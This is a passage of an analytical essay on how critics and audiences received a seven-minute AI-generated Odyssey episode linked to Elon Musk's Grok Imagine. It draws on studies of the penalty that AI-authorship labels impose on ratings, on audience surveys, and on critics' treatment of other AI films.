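If an unknown studio had posted the same seven minutes without promising historical accuracy, critics wouldn't have made the Cybertruck joke or mentioned bigotries. Hawking probably wouldn't have called Penelope a tradwife, since a wife who sends her husband to war isn't making a political statement. Mouriquand's "white" would have lost most of its force too, because few people would remark on the casting of an obscure short about ancient Greeks. The Viking ships that Alexander pointed out would still be there, but a viewer might have taken them for fantasy.

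Apart from politics, reviewers named about eleven kinds of fault, and only the complaints about period errors depend much on Musk's promise. Others, such as the long narration and the men who are hard to tell apart, would be faults whoever had paid for the episode.

Anyone can check most of these faults by watching the film, and that check is better evidence than the number of reviewers who agreed. Caldon published two weeks after the first reviews and could have read them, so his agreement with Alexander about the still faces may not be fully independent. But Musk's admirers can also see that the oars don't move. Even the hopeful post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted said there was a lot to improve.

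Reviewers who disliked Musk still saw good things in the episode. Even Hawking, who was the rudest about him, had some praise for the images.

The clearest effect of Musk's name was probably that the film got reviewed at all. National newspapers don't normally give star ratings to seven-minute videos on X. If someone unknown had posted this one, it would most likely have had no reviews.

### Opinions formed in July

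Several writers had made up their minds about the project before the film existed. On 27 July, almost three months before the release, the art site Hyperallergic covered the plan in *Tell Us, O Muse, of Elon Musk's Racist AI Version* (Lee, 2026). Film Stories' *Elon Musk absolutely should make his AI version of The Odyssey* described the project as the latest stage in a "frankly bizarre campaign" by right-wing media against Nolan. Gizmodo wrote that the demonstration clip looked terrible, "as you can probably guess".

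Den of Geek's *Elon Musk’s AI Odyssey Redo Should Kill AI Movie Talk* went further and argued that Grok can never do anything original, because it is a large language model that can only rework what already exists. This argument would count against every film made with Grok Imagine before anyone had seen it. It is also wrong about the software, because the pictures come from a video model, not the language model behind the Grok chatbot. But the article also points to Roman-style armour, brush-topped helmets and flat lighting in the July clip, and readers can check all three whatever the writer thinks of AI.

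Musk's involvement didn't always lead users to scorn a Grok Imagine production. Some praised the *Iliad* trailer that he shared in June. According to Caldon, Musk had been complaining about Nolan's film for almost nine months by early November, so he had started several months before the trailer came out.

The trailer is an imperfect comparison because people who follow AI video on X are a friendlier audience than film critics. A good trailer is also easier to make than a good episode, because it only has to make the story look exciting, not tell it.

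### What an AI label does to a rating

Psychologists can measure bias against AI more directly than anyone can by reading reviews. They show everyone the same work, tell some people that AI made it and others that a person did, and compare the ratings. Because the work is identical and they assign the labels at random, a consistent difference must come from the label.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did this with creative writing in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated a text lower when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it, apparently because it then seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. In an earlier paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), Raj, Berg and Seamans had reported that disclosure made no meaningful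 difference.

A penalty of 6.2% would lower a 3-star rating to about 2.8. Removing it would raise The Guardian's one-star rating to only 1.07 stars (1 / (1 − 0.062)) and leave The Telegraph's zero unchanged. This estimate is rough, because critics' stars aren't a laboratory scale and a few people who hate AI can penalize it much more than the average. But the typical effect is far too small to reduce a decent film to one star.

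Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people to judge passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them. Some people saw correct authorship labels, some saw false ones and some saw none. The labels shifted judgments by 13.7 percentage points in favour of passages presented as human work. The effect size (Cohen's h) was 0.28, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

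Thirteen AI models judged the same passages, and their bias was 34.3 points, two and a half times as large as the human judges'. Il Post's headline joked that the *Odyssey* hadn't convinced even Musk's own chatbot, which suggests that the chatbot had no bias against the film. But if it had been told that AI made the film, it may have been more biased than the critics.

Studies of pictures and music have found similar effects. In *Where does the bias begin*, which reports three experiments with paintings, people liked a picture less when it was labeled as AI-made, whatever it looked like. The label made less difference when the researchers supplied context that helped viewers find meaning in the picture. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of earlier research, describes people who reported stronger emotions from the same video art or music when they believed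 the artist was human.

*Human-made vs. AI-generated* found that labeling short-form online content "AI-generated" lowered the effort people perceived in it, and with it the content's value to them. A "human-made" label raised neither, presumably because people already assumed a human had made the content.

In *Know Your Author*, however, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found that labelling a story as human-written or AI-written had no reliable effect on enjoyment or perceived creativity. They gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with one of those labels or none. But if each group had about 85 people, a difference between two groups had to be at least 2.8 × √(2/85), or 0.43 standard deviations, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a smaller penalty for the AI label could easily have gone unnoticed.

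The experiment closest to cinema in subject also found no effect from telling people about the AI. In *The reel deal*, Crosby and McKenzie (2025) showed 500 Americans AI-generated film pitches, each with a synopsis, a director and a cast, and told half of them about the AI. The two groups expected to enjoy the films about equally. In *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar*, Crosby and McKenzie pointed out that people were rating ideas and probably assumed that humans would still direct and act. Viewers of the Grok episode could not assume that humans were acting.

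The best-known study to find no effect of AI labels on finished video was about advertising. The research firm MediaScience tested four kinds of AI label on 900 US viewers and found no change in how much viewers liked the ads or how well made they thought the ads were, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. The firm has also developed an AI video platform, which was part of the study, so it had reason to welcome the result. Viewers may also not care who made an ad, because they don't expect an ad to express anyone's feelings.

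These experiments tested the effect of the word "AI" but not of the name "Musk", which may matter more. Researchers could easily measure the name's effect by showing the episode to people who haven't heard of it, telling all of them that AI made it, and telling only half that it came from Musk's company. They could also ask viewers about their politics beforehand, since the name would presumably lower some people's ratings and raise others'.

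### From the laboratory to a film review

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary readers and viewers. Professional critics have more practice at explaining their reactions and have to defend them in public, which might make them fairer. But they also have more reason to be hostile, since they love an art form and many of the people who make it think AI threatens it.

There is a little evidence that experts react more strongly than ordinary viewers to learning that AI made a video. In *PaperTok* (2026), a study of AI-generated videos that explain scientific research, 66.7% of researchers and 36.0% of ordinary viewers said they trusted the videos less when told that AI had made them. Researchers judging science videos are somewhat like critics judging films, but trust in facts is different from enjoyment, and the study had only 118 participants in total.

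The film world is openly hostile to AI. The Cannes festival has barred wholly AI-generated work from competition, and the director Guillermo del Toro has said he would "rather die" than use generative AI, according to The Nerve. A critic who attended a private screening at the Cannes market admits in JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* that he would usually avoid an AI feature. At an AI film festival that Short of the Week covered, the musician and director Steven Ellison, known as Flying Lotus, scoffed at blanket dismissals of AI and recalled how people criticised him in the early 2000s for making hip-hop on a computer.

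Bias of this kind would affect some complaints more than others. In experiments, the labels change how much effort, authenticity and feeling people perceive, and "soulless", "no artistry" and Caldon's "Nobody made it" are complaints about roughly those qualities. Someone who had seen the same shots under a human director's name might not have used those words, but Penelope's face would still have changed.

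An AI label can make people look harder at a work, though. In an experiment reported by Live Science, readers who believed that AI had written a story were less absorbed in it and found more reasons to disagree with it. Ha kept checking how much of the episode remained, and a viewer that impatient has time to notice details such as the number of oars. Bias may therefore have led reviewers to list more faults, even where those faults are real.

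How much people like a work can also affect who they think made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. According to the paper, most experiments on labels fix what people believe about the maker, so they can't show this effect. The X user who complained that one could still tell AI had made the *Odyssey* may partly have meant that the film was bad.

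### What audiences say about AI in film

Ordinary viewers are also wary of AI, especially the way this film used it. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) found that slightly more Americans were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI for sound effects (+11 points), visual effects (+10), animation (+7) and dubbing (+2). People objected most to digital copies of actors and wholly synthetic performers. About a third were indifferent to all of these uses.

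A second survey report, Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026), found that film and television viewers are most uncomfortable when AI generates the whole work or replaces human performance. The *Odyssey* episode used AI figures in every role, so it started at a disadvantage compared with a conventional film with AI-generated waves.

Interest in films and shows written with AI had also fallen between May and November 2025 in every generation that Luminate surveyed. In Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content*, people aged 13 to 17, unlike audiences in general, were positive on balance about AI in every medium. They were 58 points more positive about AI-scripted films and television than those aged 18 to 24.

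People who dislike AI in one medium may tolerate it in another, but AI is also unpopular in advertising. In Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), 49% viewed AI-made ads negatively and 19% positively. Together with MediaScience's experiment, this suggests that people can disapprove of AI ads in general and still like a particular one.

An older survey, *More Than Half of U.S. Consumers Prefer Films Made by Humans* (Monteiro, 2024), reported that 52% of Americans would rather watch a human-made film rated 7 out of 10 than an AI-made film rated 9. That is a much larger bias against AI films than 6.2%, but the survey measured which film people would choose, and the bias may shrink once they are watching.

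Hiding the use of AI might not help much. In YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), 41% of US adults thought they would recognise an AI-generated character in a live-action film, 15% thought they wouldn't and 43% weren't sure. The survey measured confidence, so it is unclear how many of the 41% are right.

### How critics treated AI films without Musk

Most of the prominent AI films by people other than Musk got only somewhat better reviews than this episode, and some got no better, which suggests that reviewers were not mainly punishing Musk.

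The closest comparison is *On This Day... 1776*, a series about the American Revolution by Darren Aronofsky, the director of *Black Swan*. Like the *Odyssey*, it had episodes a few minutes long and set AI-generated figures in a famous past. Its producers at Time Studios promised a "thoughtful, creative, artist-led use of AI". *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* collects some of the responses. The A.V. Club called it ugly, CNET called it a "hellish broth" of AI slop and bad human choices, and The Guardian wrote that Aronofsky had drowned himself in slop. Futurism's *Slop Begets Slop* mocked the colonists' houses for their modern vinyl siding.

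*Dreams of Violets*, Ash Koosha's 74-minute, $2,000 feature about the protests in Iran, had a more divided reception at the Tribeca festival in June 2026. TheWrap found it uneven and often frustrating but worth discussing. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* called it an insult to filmmakers everywhere and to the Iranians whose deaths it dramatizes.

The faults that critics found in the two works are familiar.

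| | *Odyssey* episode | *Dreams of Violets* | *On This Day... 1776* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | Still faces, odd movement | Unnatural stiffness, generic expressions | Waxen characters |
| Camera and editing | Restless cutting | Distracting quick cuts | Repetitive camera movements |
| Speech | Stilted delivery, poor lip sync | Muddy, disconnected from the images | – |
| Story | Hints instead of scenes | No clear thread | – |
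| Period errors | Viking ships, medieval swords | – | Vinyl siding |

Koosha isn't Musk, and TheWrap's critic sympathised with the subject of his film, so dislike of the maker can't explain the criticism of its stiff figures. Dislike of AI still could, since all three works are labelled as AI, but the critic didn't dismiss the film and still described the stiffness as impossible to ignore.

TheWrap's review also shows that a maker's motives can help a film. The critic found Koosha's reasons for making the film more interesting than the way it was made, and came to see it as a way round censorship for filmmakers who can't openly depict what governments do. Musk's motives had the opposite effect on Schwartz. In both cases the context changed what the film seemed to mean, much as it did for the paintings.

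Critics could be very harsh about an AI film even when Musk was not involved. *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute action fantasy, had no political cause to help or hurt it. A team of 15 in Kazakhstan made it in 14 days, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. In *The sheer hell of Hell Grind, a fully AI-generated movie*, Bleasdale said, in stronger words, that it pointed the way to the future only because the future is bad.

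*The 2025 Reply Film Festival showed me what AI cinema looks like*, published by TechRadar, which also ran Schwartz's attack on the *Odyssey*, praises the AI short *Love at First Sight* as inspiring and well made. The reviewer could still tell that the actors were AI-generated, which broke the illusion, but liked the film anyway.

That reviewer had gone to a festival of AI films, presumably out of some interest in them. People who volunteer to watch such work are likely to be more generous than a newspaper critic assigned to review a Musk video, but they still find faults. Brian Welk of the film site IndieWire watched six hours of AI shorts for the same festival's 2026 jury. According to gen-ai.news' *What I Learned Watching Six Hours of Gen-AI Short Films* (2026), he kept finding the same visual styles and a gap between technical novelty and storytelling. Welk was writing before the *Odyssey*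 came out, and Hawking and Ha made much the same criticisms of it.

### The standard that Musk set

Owen Gleiberman of Variety called *Dreams of Violets* "mostly a bust" as a movie but wrote that "as an AI showreel it's something more", in a sentence quoted on Rotten Tomatoes' page for the film. Critics could have split their verdict on the *Odyssey* episode in a similar way. Ha's praise for the sailing shots would suit a showreel review.

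Hawking refused to judge the episode as a technology demonstration because, he wrote, "this is meant to be more than a tech demo". He was judging it by what Musk and Wonder Studios had advertised, so it is hard to call his judgment biased.

Nolan's film was a very high standard for the episode to meet. The critics' consensus on Rotten Tomatoes credits it with "majestic sweep" and with giving the myth "primal human feeling". Critics would not normally compare a Hollywood epic with a short by a handful of people, but Musk invited the comparison in July. By October it was in the headlines, including Fortune's, which contrasted a promised epic with "a seven-minute glitch".

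The promise made some faults matter more than others. If the Grok Imagine account had posted the same film in October as a test of its new features, few people would have complained that it was short, that it barely touched Homer's plot or that Penelope and Odysseus never properly argue. Viewers would probably have criticized the oars and the faces just as harshly, because people watch a demonstration mainly for its images.
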